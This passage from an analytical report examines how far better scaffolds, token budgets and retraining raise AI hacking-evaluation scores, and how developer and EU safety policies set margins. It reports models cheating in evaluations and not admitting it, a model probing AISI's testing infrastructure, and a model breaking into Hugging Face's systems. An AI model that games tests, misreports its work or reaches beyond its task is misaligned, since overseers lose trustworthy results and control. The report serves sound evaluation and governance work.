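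METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although each row covers the same model and the same runs. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. Counting those runs as failures can make the score too low, because the model might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

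An outsider who ran GPT-5.6 Sol and accepted every passing answer could therefore report a huge gain over METR's 11.3 hours without improving the elicitation. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact task instructions can influence how often a model cheats. A new scaffold could thus raise the score by making the model more capable or more willing to break the rules, and the success rate alone does not distinguish the two.

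Cheating is also common in hacking tests. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined tried to cheat in some of its cyber evaluations without being prompted to. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task, or probed the testing software for the answer. Cheating did not clearly rise or fall with ability.

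In one case, AISI had accidentally set up an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

AISI used a second AI model to look for cheating and treats its counts as lower bounds. Asking the tested models about their cheating was unreliable, because they did not always admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores. Its token-budget results should be fairly safe from cheating. Small teams' re-runs of public benchmarks are more exposed, as the agents that copied published flags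 showed.

Models differ greatly in how often they cheat, which also distorts comparisons between them. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety risks, published results on how often agents exploit a flawed scoring system instead of doing the task. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test had only 25 scenarios, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 4% and 63% is large enough to change a ranking on a badly protected benchmark.

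The usual rule of counting cheating as failure discards some relevant information in a hacking evaluation. A model that breaks into the scoring software has failed the task, but it has shown some ability to find and exploit a weakness, so testers would do better to record such runs separately.

### The dispute over an overhang

METR's comparison of scaffolds bears on a wider argument among people who work on AI safety. Some of them believe that released models have a large "overhang" of abilities that nobody has yet learned to bring out. They argue that developers hurry on to the next model before studying the current one, and that people can still get much better results by learning to write better prompts. They expect that in a few years users will know far more about getting work out of today's models, even if nobody can name the methods now. They conclude that safety rules that apply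 once a test detects a certain level of ability will take effect too late. They also point to products such as Claude Code, which they say exist because scaffolding makes models much better at coding.

In reply, sceptics point to METR's 2024 experiment, in which its own scaffold work added far less than OpenAI's post-training. They conclude that METR would have gained more by waiting about six months for developers to improve their training, and that even the best scaffold from three years later would not have changed the results drastically. They also argue that developers now use reinforcement learning on many tasks with checkable answers, and that this training brings out much of what a model can do on similar tasks.

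The February 2026 check supports the sceptics on one point. It answers the complaint that METR is not in the business of building coding agents, since products from companies that are in that business did no better on METR's tasks. But it covered only two models and compared only existing scaffolds, so it could not rule out better methods that nobody had invented yet, which are the main concern of the overhang argument.

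Changes outside a model's basic training have also made a large difference in some cases. Some sceptics accept that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length, showed that earlier post-training had left a lot of ability unused. A more recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral scaffold and 99.9% with one called the Provider Adapter, a 37-point gap that a tester using only the neutral scaffold would have missed.

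Even the sceptics expect more hidden ability on tasks where success is hard to check. METR's November results are consistent with that. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results can't show whether the models lacked the ability or METR had not found how to elicit it.

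The comparison with waiting six months is more useful for forecasting than for deciding whether to release a model. Abilities that the first tests missed matter less once attackers can switch to a stronger public successor. But if the developer restricts the successor, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, most attackers have to keep using the older model, and those missed abilities matter for longer.

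### What carries over to hacking

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR did not report the scaffold comparison for the cybersecurity tasks alone. The finding that a plain loop with ordinary tools can match an elaborate product will probably carry over to them, because much of the work is similar to the other tasks. In both, an agent runs commands, reads the output and corrects its mistakes.

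The student competition that Tang and colleagues studied supports this finding, since Claude Code did nearly as well as the best agent and better than both agents built for hacking. METR did not enter its own scaffolds, but they are closer to Claude Code than to the hacking agents in how much freedom they give the model. METR uses practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each new model before measuring it, so the lack of a further gain applies only to testers who prepare in a similar way.

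Neither Claude Code nor Codex is a hacking product, so the comparison doesn't measure how much specialist tools would add, such as a debugger or an automatic check for crashes like those in Naptime. METR's tasks also don't let an agent keep trying until an exploit works, as some attackers can. Refusals could lower a commercial product's score on hacking tasks.

The effect of the token budget may not carry over either. METR's flat result for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code does not necessarily conflict with AISI's large gains on cyber tasks, because METR started from 8 million tokens and AISI from 2.5 million.

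The horizons do not transfer between fields. When METR applied its method elsewhere, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. A model that handles hours of command-line work could therefore fail a hacking task that depends on a graphical program. A scaffold that supplied the same information as text might then produce a much larger gain than any METR found.

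## What developers' rules and official testers allow for now

Developers have to choose safeguards using measurements as uncertain as METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, so their rules need to allow for ability that the tests missed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published such rules.

In most of these policies, a developer names the worst risks, sets ability thresholds for each, tests whether a model has reached them and adds safeguards if it has. All members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, name advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum adds that thresholds for cyber risk can be hard to set and evaluate. A developer can allow for later gains from better prompting, tools and agent software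 by testing harder, by adding safeguards before a score reaches the threshold, or by testing again after release.

### Anthropic's move from a fixed buffer to regular reports

Anthropic at first set numerical requirements, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The first version, from September 2023, required it to spend 1% of compute on elicitation, keep a sixfold buffer between its tests and the dangerous level of ability, and repeat the tests every three months or after a fourfold rise in "effective compute". This measure counts better algorithms as well as more computing, so a training method that gets the same result from half the computing doubles effective compute.

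If effective compute could rise fourfold before the next test, the sixfold buffer left only a factor of 1.5 for better prompts, tools and scaffolds. A released model no longer in training had the whole buffer, but sixfold covers only the bottom of the 5- to 20-fold range that Epoch AI gave for typical gains.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one subject area Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence. It considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. An employee who worked on the policy later said that the tests had missed a significant amount of ability, but that the models were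 so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

Anthropic then dropped the 1% and the sixfold buffer. It instead promised to match the effort of likely attackers and to informally estimate how further research would raise the scores. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve their methods.

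Under Section 3 of version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested in full. A model met this standard after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Anthropic counted months because it had no way to measure the improvements. The check applied to existing models as well as new ones, so better elicitation could lead Anthropic to retest a released model.

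A model that qualified got a comprehensive assessment. Testers had to use a version without safety training and consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could afford. Anthropic then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It counted techniques as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use them without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure.

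The allowance was meant to cover someone stealing the model, or modifying it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service, in the months after the test. Anthropic conceded that these effects were very difficult to estimate. If it could not make the case that the model was below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

However, Anthropic never tied this procedure to a threshold for hacking. It had thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but listed cyber operations separately as a subject of "ongoing assessment" and promised specialised tests for them either before or after release.

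#### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined levels of ability and the safeguards each required, and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not provide them. Anthropic said it made the change because a developer pausing alone might let competitors with weaker protections set the pace. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

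Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, no longer contains the fourfold trigger or the six-month rule. It requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly available models. Each report must include capability test results, the safeguards in place and Anthropic's reasoning about the remaining risk. The policy contains no figure for elicitation effort or a safety margin, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

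Anthropic therefore reviews released models again for the report at least twice a year, but it does not have to repeat the tests with better elicitation each time. It must also publish an analysis between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks in certain areas. It does not have to publish one when an outsider discovers a better scaffold for an existing model.

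Version 3.4 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but still none for hacking. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet a Californian transparency law.

The policy includes one target that depends on what outsiders can find. Anthropic plans to improve its internal testing until its staff find more ways round its safeguards than all its bug bounty participants combined. A similar target for hacking ability, with an internal team trying to beat the best outside scaffold, would address post-release gains much more directly than a fixed buffer.

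### OpenAI's rule for models it cannot clear

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of dangerous ability. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A "Critical" model could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. In cyber, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

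Under the April 2025 text of the framework, OpenAI's testers are to use the strongest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. They should adapt the tests to the access that outsiders will have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights OpenAI plans to publish, as it did with gpt-oss. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may later do, and commits to following new elicitation techniques and updating its assessments. It gives no figure for how far later capability may exceed that bound.

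The margin comes from how OpenAI handles doubt. Suppose a model would be High if it could solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and it solves 45% in testing. A rule based only on the test score would put the model below the threshold. But if the evaluators think better elicitation could plausibly raise the score to 65%, they cannot rule out that the model is High, so OpenAI applies the High safeguards. In this example, that adds a margin of at least 15 points. A real margin is harder to express as a number because OpenAI defines its levels by what a model can do in the world, not by one score.

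OpenAI used this approach for biology in 2025 and for hacking in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the model's system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cyber but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Later tests by Lyptus Research support the caution, since a larger token budget more than tripled the model's time horizon on hacking tasks. The result does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but a precautionary classification should allow for a gain of that size.

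#### Astra

OpenAI did something similar one level higher with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level because of strong preliminary test results, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had not yet classified the model and continued testing, but it paused any work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools.

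OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, from 7 August, the company required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, even outside training and evaluation. On 18 August, a large share of Astra's training and test runs were still on hold while staff moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing it monitored. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release next, partly because another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

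On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in cyber, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The precaution put Astra under stricter controls more than three weeks earlier than a rule that waited for a confirmed score would have. This is only moderate evidence that the approach works, because it is one case and OpenAI both ran the tests and made the classification.

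When evaluators ask what they can rule out, they can set a larger margin where they are more uncertain. A fixed buffer of 10 points would be too small for a model whose score is still rising at the token limit and too large for one whose score has clearly levelled off.

The weakness is that nobody outside OpenAI can check how much doubt the company considers enough. Two evaluators with the same results could reach opposite conclusions, and commercial pressure gives a company reason to be the more confident of the two. Evaluators who used a poor scaffold may also be confident for the wrong reason, as Meta's testers were before Project Naptime.

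#### The promised revision

On 18 August OpenAI also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that work had begun. OpenAI wanted the new version to bring together its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and release. In May it had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices fit Californian and EU requirements, and had described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for both.

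In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new practices. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to write a structured argument about risk before continuing any advanced training run of the kind OpenAI had paused in August. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before public release. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

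OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement for its April 2025 framework by early December 2026. The stage reviews give OpenAI more chances before release to notice that a model has become more capable. It is unclear whether the revision will add a rule about elicitation after release or a numerical safety margin.

### Google DeepMind's early-warning thresholds

Google DeepMind builds its safety margin into its tests. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. For each level, evaluators choose tests and set an alert threshold below the critical level. A model that crosses the alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of testing, so the company must prepare its response. Evaluators should give the model suitable scaffolding, and can lower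 the alert threshold or test more often if progress speeds up.

An alert threshold is easier to check than a judgement about what can't be ruled out, because the developer sets the threshold before seeing the result. In spring 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its alert threshold for cyber without reaching the critical level. Google responded by speeding up its work on safeguards.

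In the first version of the framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In the 2025 version, it committed only to testing its strongest models regularly. It has never stated a general size for the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level, and a gap large enough to cover training progress may not also cover a much better scaffold.

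### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, has the most explicit requirements on both elicitation and safety margin.

Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2, the provision on elicitation. Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that reduce the risk of underestimating a model, including when the model behaves deceptively during a test. The methods must match what potential attackers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. Examples include fine-tuning and changing the test-time computing, scaffold, tools and prompts.

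The "state of the art" standard rises over time. In 2024 a tester could reasonably have argued that a small token budget was normal practice. Since AISI and Irregular published their token-budget results in March 2026, such a budget has been harder to defend. The Institute's summary lists flexible token limits among the ways developers already adapt their cyber tests. But the standard is still open to dispute, because competent teams can disagree about which scaffold is best.

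Measure 4.1 of the Code requires signatories to include a safety margin appropriate to the risk when they decide whether it is acceptable. The margin should take into account uncertainties, including that a model's capabilities may improve after the assessment and that testers may not have drawn out its full capabilities. Signatories must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been and whether someone might get round the safeguards.

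Together, under-elicitation and later improvement cover the elicitation gap. The reference to past accuracy is particularly useful because it gives developers a reason to compare their earlier scores with what outsiders later achieved with the same models. For example, if a developer's tests had twice underestimated its models by 20 points, a margin of 5 would be hard to justify.

The Code gives no number, however, and leaves the developer to make the first decision about what is "appropriate". METR (2025) wrote a template for companies that want to turn the Code into their own policy, and it keeps the same wording. The template calls for "appropriate safety margins", state-of-the-art elicitation, and light or full evaluations at set points, but it gives no method for calculating the margin.

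The Code also has the clearest requirement for a check after release. Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update their report on a model when they have reason to believe their case for its safety no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools or more computing power at test time. For their most capable models on the market, they must send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless the model is unchanged or a stronger one will replace it within a month.

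### Guidance for testers

Official testers need to produce scores that such rules can rely on. AISI spent two months standardising its elicitation experiments and turned the result into a checklist, which it uses across its work on cyber, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. Researchers start by choosing a baseline, deciding which analysis they will run and doing a small pilot study. They keep practice data apart from test data, as METR also recommends, and report failed techniques as well as successful ones so that colleagues do not repeat the work.

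The checklist also covers how to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers find and fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and go through prompting techniques that might help. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this work as norms that will keep changing, and has a working group to update them.

AISI compares the gains from elicitation to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, the same range as in the 2023 review, but does not turn this into a safety margin for testers to add. It sees more promise in using elicitation experiments to forecast capabilities, reasoning that what an expert team can get out of a model today shows what weaker teams or later models will soon do. This is sensible for post-release gains, since Palisade's and Google's best scores came from specialists, but it can only predict gains from methods that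 AISI's staff have explored.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practice among its members, distinguishes tests by how directly they measure danger. A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests a particular skill that experts think attackers lack. A threat simulation runs through a large part of an attack from start to finish.

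Relative assessments require the fewest resources, and the Forum advises testers to prompt both models in the same way for a fair comparison. For hacking, this can mislead testers because newer models gain more from large token budgets. Two models could perform similarly under a small token limit, yet the older model's safety record would still be poor evidence about the newer one. The Forum recognises part of the problem, warning that a model with a new kind of ability may need a separate assessment even if its benchmark scores are unremarkable.

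It also recommends running tests several times with varied prompts and checking for refusals, contaminated training data and deliberate underperformance by the model. Developers can learn from how people use earlier models. These are descriptions of good practice that members do not have to follow.

### Figures and later checks

These rules contain fewer numbers than they did in 2023, and those that remain concern the timing of reviews, not the size of the safety margin.

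| Rule | Margin | When the developer must look again |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | sixfold in effective compute | every three months, or after a fourfold rise in effective compute |
| Anthropic's policy, October 2024 to February 2026 | informal forecast, no figure | six months of better elicitation, or a fourfold rise |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | no figure | a Risk Report every three to six months |
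| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | safeguards apply if it cannot rule out the level | no fixed interval, but it undertakes to update assessments as techniques improve |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | alert threshold below the critical level, no general figure | regularly, or more often if progress speeds up |
| EU Code, 2025 | "appropriate", no figure | every six months for the strongest models, with exceptions, and when the safety case weakens |

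Anthropic dropped its figure on the grounds that nobody could predict the right buffer, which was a fair reason in 2024. Most of the evidence on hacking is newer than that decision. A number based on this evidence would still be uncertain, but a developer could publish one with its reasons and correct it when outsiders beat the forecast. Without a number, it is hard to tell afterwards whether the margin was too small.

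Six months is also a long time between reviews of hacking ability. OpenAI's models went from a precautionary High in February 2026 to Critical in September. Most of that change came from new models, which developers test before release anyway. But the March 2026 finding about token budgets applied immediately to every recent model on the market, and a developer on a six-month schedule could have waited until September to act on it. A review triggered by a published result, as under the EU Code, would be quicker if the developer accepts that the result undermines its earlier case.

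A late discovery is also useful only if the developer can still restrict the model. Anthropic noted in its 2025 policy that its required safeguard tests might be difficult or impossible to pass for a model with published weights, because fine-tuning probably removes safeguards easily. For such a model, a check six months after release can only inform defenders and the next release decision.

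## Comparing the gains and working out a safety margin

Most of these rules leave the size of the margin to the developer, who has to estimate it from gains that other people have measured. An average of those gains would mean little, because they range from nothing detectable to 69 percentage points on a single attempt, and the first tests varied just as much in quality.

| Case | First test | What changed | Same model? | Gain | Main doubt |
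|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-4 | basic scaffold with two tools | better tools, prompts and choice of actions | yes | 8 points | could be chance; 2 of 195 tasks were hacking |
| Naptime, buffer overflow | one answer, no tools or reasoning | tools and feedback | yes | 69 points on one attempt | very weak first test |
| Naptime, corrected advanced tests | the same, with better crash detection | tools and 20 attempts | yes | 29 points | small artificial programs |
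| InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o | ten turns, little memory | new scaffold, up to five attempts | yes | 62 points | team tuned the agent on the tasks it reported |
| Student competition, Sonnet 4.5 | published Cybench agent | best of four agents | yes | 53 points | 17 tasks |
| InterCode-CTF, Qwen 32B | one attempt | ten attempts | yes | about 23 points | small model, easy tasks |
| Linux privilege escalation, Qwen 4B | prompting only | retraining | new parameters | 52 points | little transfer to a new type of weakness |
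| gpt-oss | heavily trained before release | more training on hacking | new parameters | not enough to match o3 | the developer tested its own model |
| Cybench, Opus 4.8 | $0.80 per attempt | about $2.10 per attempt | yes | 19 points | wide interval |
| Joint international test, Model E | 2.5 million tokens | 5 million tokens | yes | almost none | model often repeated itself |
| AISI tasks, leading models | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | yes | sevenfold horizon | few long tasks |
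| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex | 2 million tokens | 10 million tokens | yes | 3.4-fold horizon | one model |
| METR, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | METR's tuned scaffolds | Claude Code and Codex | yes | none detected | no separate result for hacking |

The list probably overstates the typical gain, because people have more reason to publish a re-test that raises a score than one that changes nothing. The results near zero come from organisations that test models as part of their regular work.

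### What predicts a large gain

A weak first test is the best predictor of a large gain. The three largest gains came from re-testing models that had started with no tools, very little memory or a poorly suited agent. Measured from a better starting point, these gains shrink to about 9 points on InterCode-CTF and 6 in the student competition, close to the 8 points that METR (2024) added to its own basic scaffold. Chance could explain any one of these results, but together they suggest that a better scaffold adds less than 10 points to a competent general agent.

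Extra attempts and longer runs added more, even for models that already had good tools. They raised scores by 29 and 23 points in the two groups of Naptime tests, and by 19 points for Opus 4.8 on Cybench.

Gains are also larger where an agent can tell whether it has succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues compared models that learned whether each answer was right with models that received only an acknowledgement. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. The gap was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where a model can run the software itself, with gains of 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Hackers can usually tell from the target whether an attack worked, but they get much less feedback on other parts of an intrusion, such as whether anyone has noticed them, so gains there may be smaller.

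Some of the measured gain would be hard to use without feedback on whether an answer is right. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on the medical benchmark, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Newer models gain more from the same change. On AISI's corporate network range, GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. AISI also found that moving from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau and no technical skill needed from the person running the model. Unlike a longer run, which anyone with the money can buy, a better scaffold takes some expertise to build.

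The effect of having the weights is the hardest to predict, because it depends on how much relevant training the developer has already done. That is probably why retraining helped the small Qwen model a lot but gpt-oss only a little.

### METR's example protocol

In March 2024, METR published an example protocol for turning a test result into a decision. METR designed it for AI systems that could cause serious harm without a person directing each step, but the method also applies to hacking.

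The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level n holds tasks of 4ⁿ to 4ⁿ⁺¹ minutes, so level 0 covers one to four minutes and level 6 covers roughly 64 to 256 hours. The tester averages the success rates within each level and adds up the seven averages. If the total is S, the model's horizon in hours is

H = 4^S / 60.

One of METR's illustrative models solves every task at level 0, then 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the next four levels, and none beyond that. These success rates add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours.

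Because the total is an exponent, a fixed gain in points always multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If better elicitation added 10 points at each of levels 2 to 5, this model's horizon would rise from 1.7 to 3.0 hours. The same gain at any four levels would raise a horizon of 8.2 hours to about 14 hours. METR's later time horizons come from a fitted curve, so they are not interchangeable with these.

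Before comparing the score with a threshold, the developer raises it to what the model could plausibly reach after the decision. The adjustment has to cover the extra training if the developer is about to train a larger model, and fine-tuning by outsiders if it is about to publish the weights. It could also cover a set number of months of elicitation. METR gave no formula for these adjustments. It had only its own rough measurements of elicitation gains, and it proposed experiments to measure how the horizon grows with effort.

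The developer then compares the adjusted score with a separate threshold for each action, such as storing the weights, using the model internally or releasing it. To set these thresholds, it must decide how much risk it will accept and estimate how likely a model with a given score is to cause a catastrophe. METR gives the example of keeping the chance of catastrophe below 1% over a developer's whole existence, which might mean below 0.1% for the next few increases in scale.

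METR also had a rule for chance variation. If a developer's safety argument requires 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, and the 95% interval includes the threshold, the developer must run more tests or treat the model as above it.

METR was not ready to defend a general set of thresholds, but it offered one bound that it called very conservative: if a model's horizon under the protocol is below one hour, none of these actions, including a further fourfold increase in effective compute, is likely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm.

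The one-hour bound was useful for clearing the models of early 2024, but today's leading models exceed it. By METR's later measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours. A score above one hour is weak evidence of danger, since METR set the bound low on purpose. METR thought that a developer that crossed such an early threshold should often pause and build better tests before adopting expensive safeguards. The bound also does not cover harm from models that only assist people, such as a weaker model that a skilled hacker uses for parts of an attack.

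### A worked example

AISI has published figures that can be used to adjust for token budgets. It estimates that leading models have an 80% horizon on its hacking tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model whose 80% horizon reaches 20 hours. No developer is known to use this threshold, which is AISI's estimate of how long an expert would need to complete its range "The Last Ones".

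The budget grew 20-fold and the horizon sevenfold, so the horizon was roughly proportional to the budget to the power of 0.65. Each doubling of the budget therefore multiplied the horizon by about 1.57.

| Estimate | Horizon | Against the 20-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Measured with 2.5 million tokens | 2 hours | a tenth of it |
| Adjusted to 50 million tokens | 14 hours | 70% of it |
| Adjusted to 50 million tokens, with a further 1.5-fold allowance for better scaffolds | 21 hours | just above |
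| Adjusted to 100 million tokens, if the same relationship holds | 22 hours | just above |

A developer using the unadjusted score would conclude that the model was far below the threshold. After the budget adjustment, the model is close to the threshold, and almost any further allowance puts it above. The 1.5-fold allowance is an assumption, slightly smaller than the 1.7-fold rise that adding 10 points at four levels would produce under METR's formula.

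The uncertainty in the estimates matters as much as the allowance. METR puts the usual error in a time horizon at about a factor of two in each direction. If the same holds for AISI's estimate, the adjusted horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 28 hours. That interval includes the threshold, so METR's rule would have the developer test further or apply the safeguards. The threshold is uncertain too, because AISI estimated in an earlier paper that the cyber range would take an expert 14 hours, the same as the adjusted horizon.

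The developer can also express the sevenfold gain in months. It is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at AISI's 4.7-month doubling time and about 8 months if the trend is 60% steeper.

The 8-month figure mixes two measurements, however. The 4.7 months describes models released since late 2024, while AISI measured the 60% on models from the past year only. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times for that shorter period, and they are much faster:

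| Trend | Doubling time | Sevenfold gain in months |
|---|---|---|
| Since late 2024, 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months | 13 |
| The same, made 60% steeper | 2.9 months | 8 |
| Past year, 2.5 million tokens | 67 to 91 days | 6 to 8 |
| Past year, 50 million tokens | 40 to 50 days | 4 to 5 |

The right row depends on what the developer wants to know. To estimate how soon a new model will do with 2.5 million tokens what this one does with 50 million, the developer should use the trend at the small budget, which gives 6 to 13 months. The trend at the large budget gives an estimate of how long ago leading models with 50 million tokens had a horizon of only two hours, which is four or five months.

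### Points, multiples or months

A margin in percentage points is the easiest to apply and check. It works for a model that solves between about 20% and 70% of the tasks. It fails when a model solves nearly all of them, because the model may still gain a lot on tasks longer than those in the test. A margin worked out on one set of tasks also cannot be applied to another, because 20 points on high-school exercises represents a different gain in ability from 20 points on a professional competition.

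A horizon multiple has no ceiling and can be compared directly with a threshold in hours. But the tester has to know how long each task takes a person, and needs tasks longer than the threshold. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so every figure above 12 hours in the worked example is an extrapolation.

Months are the easiest unit for people who plan defences, because they can compare them with release dates and patching schedules. But months are also the least stable unit, as the same sevenfold gain converted to anywhere from 4 to 13 months. A margin in months may also mislead people into thinking that a released model will improve at the rate of the trend, which describes progress from one model to the next.

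When any of the three units is used in place of testing, testers must assume that a gain measured on other models applies to the new one, but gains from larger budgets have been growing with each generation. It is usually better to run the new model with a large budget and then add a smaller allowance for what the test left out. AISI spent roughly $10 per run with 50 million tokens, which is a small expense given the consequences of a wrong decision about release.

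After such a test, the remaining margin has to cover better scaffolds, more attempts, budgets beyond the tester's limit and, where outsiders can get the weights, retraining. If the score stopped rising well before the limit, and the records do not show the model repeating the same steps or giving up early, the allowance for larger budgets can be small. If the score was still rising, as it was for all ten models on AISI's tasks, the tester should allow for at least one or two more doublings of the budget. In the worked example, two doublings would multiply the horizon by about 2.5.

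A residual of this kind covers users of a hosted model. For a model with published weights, a developer would also have to allow for retraining, where measured gains range from almost nothing to 52 points on a narrow skill.

### Counting the same gain twice

Several of the published gains overlap, so combining them can greatly overstate the total. Suppose a tester measures a 14-hour horizon with 50 million tokens, then applies the sevenfold multiple as a general allowance for elicitation. The result, 98 hours, counts the effect of the token budget twice, because the 14-hour measurement already includes it.

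Testers can easily count the same gain twice when its sources have different names. METR's 8 points came partly from making its agent less likely to break, so a tester who counts spurious failures as successes and then adds 8 points for later scaffold work partly corrects the same faults twice. The range of 5 to 20 in Epoch AI's summary, which many people use as a general figure for post-training gains, includes tools, prompting and scaffolding. Applying the full range to a model that already had all of these would also overstate the margin.

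Expressing margins in months can lead to another error. A developer might add 13 months for the small budget and then six more for progress before its next review, using the same trend for both. The extra six months would be right for a decision about training a successor, but for a released model, most of the progress they represent will happen in other models.

Adding up separate gains can also underestimate their combined effect. On the corrected Naptime tests, 20 attempts without tools added 6 points and tools with a single attempt added 6, but the two together added 29. By contrast, in the experiment with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, revising the prompt after each failure added almost nothing beyond what ten plain attempts achieved.

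In a 2024 forecasting paper written as part of the non-profit SaferAI's risk-assessment work, Eli and Joel named how enhancements combine as one of their main uncertainties. A tester can avoid much of this problem by testing with the best tools, a large budget and repeated attempts together, and keeping the margin for anything that run did not include.

### What falling prices change

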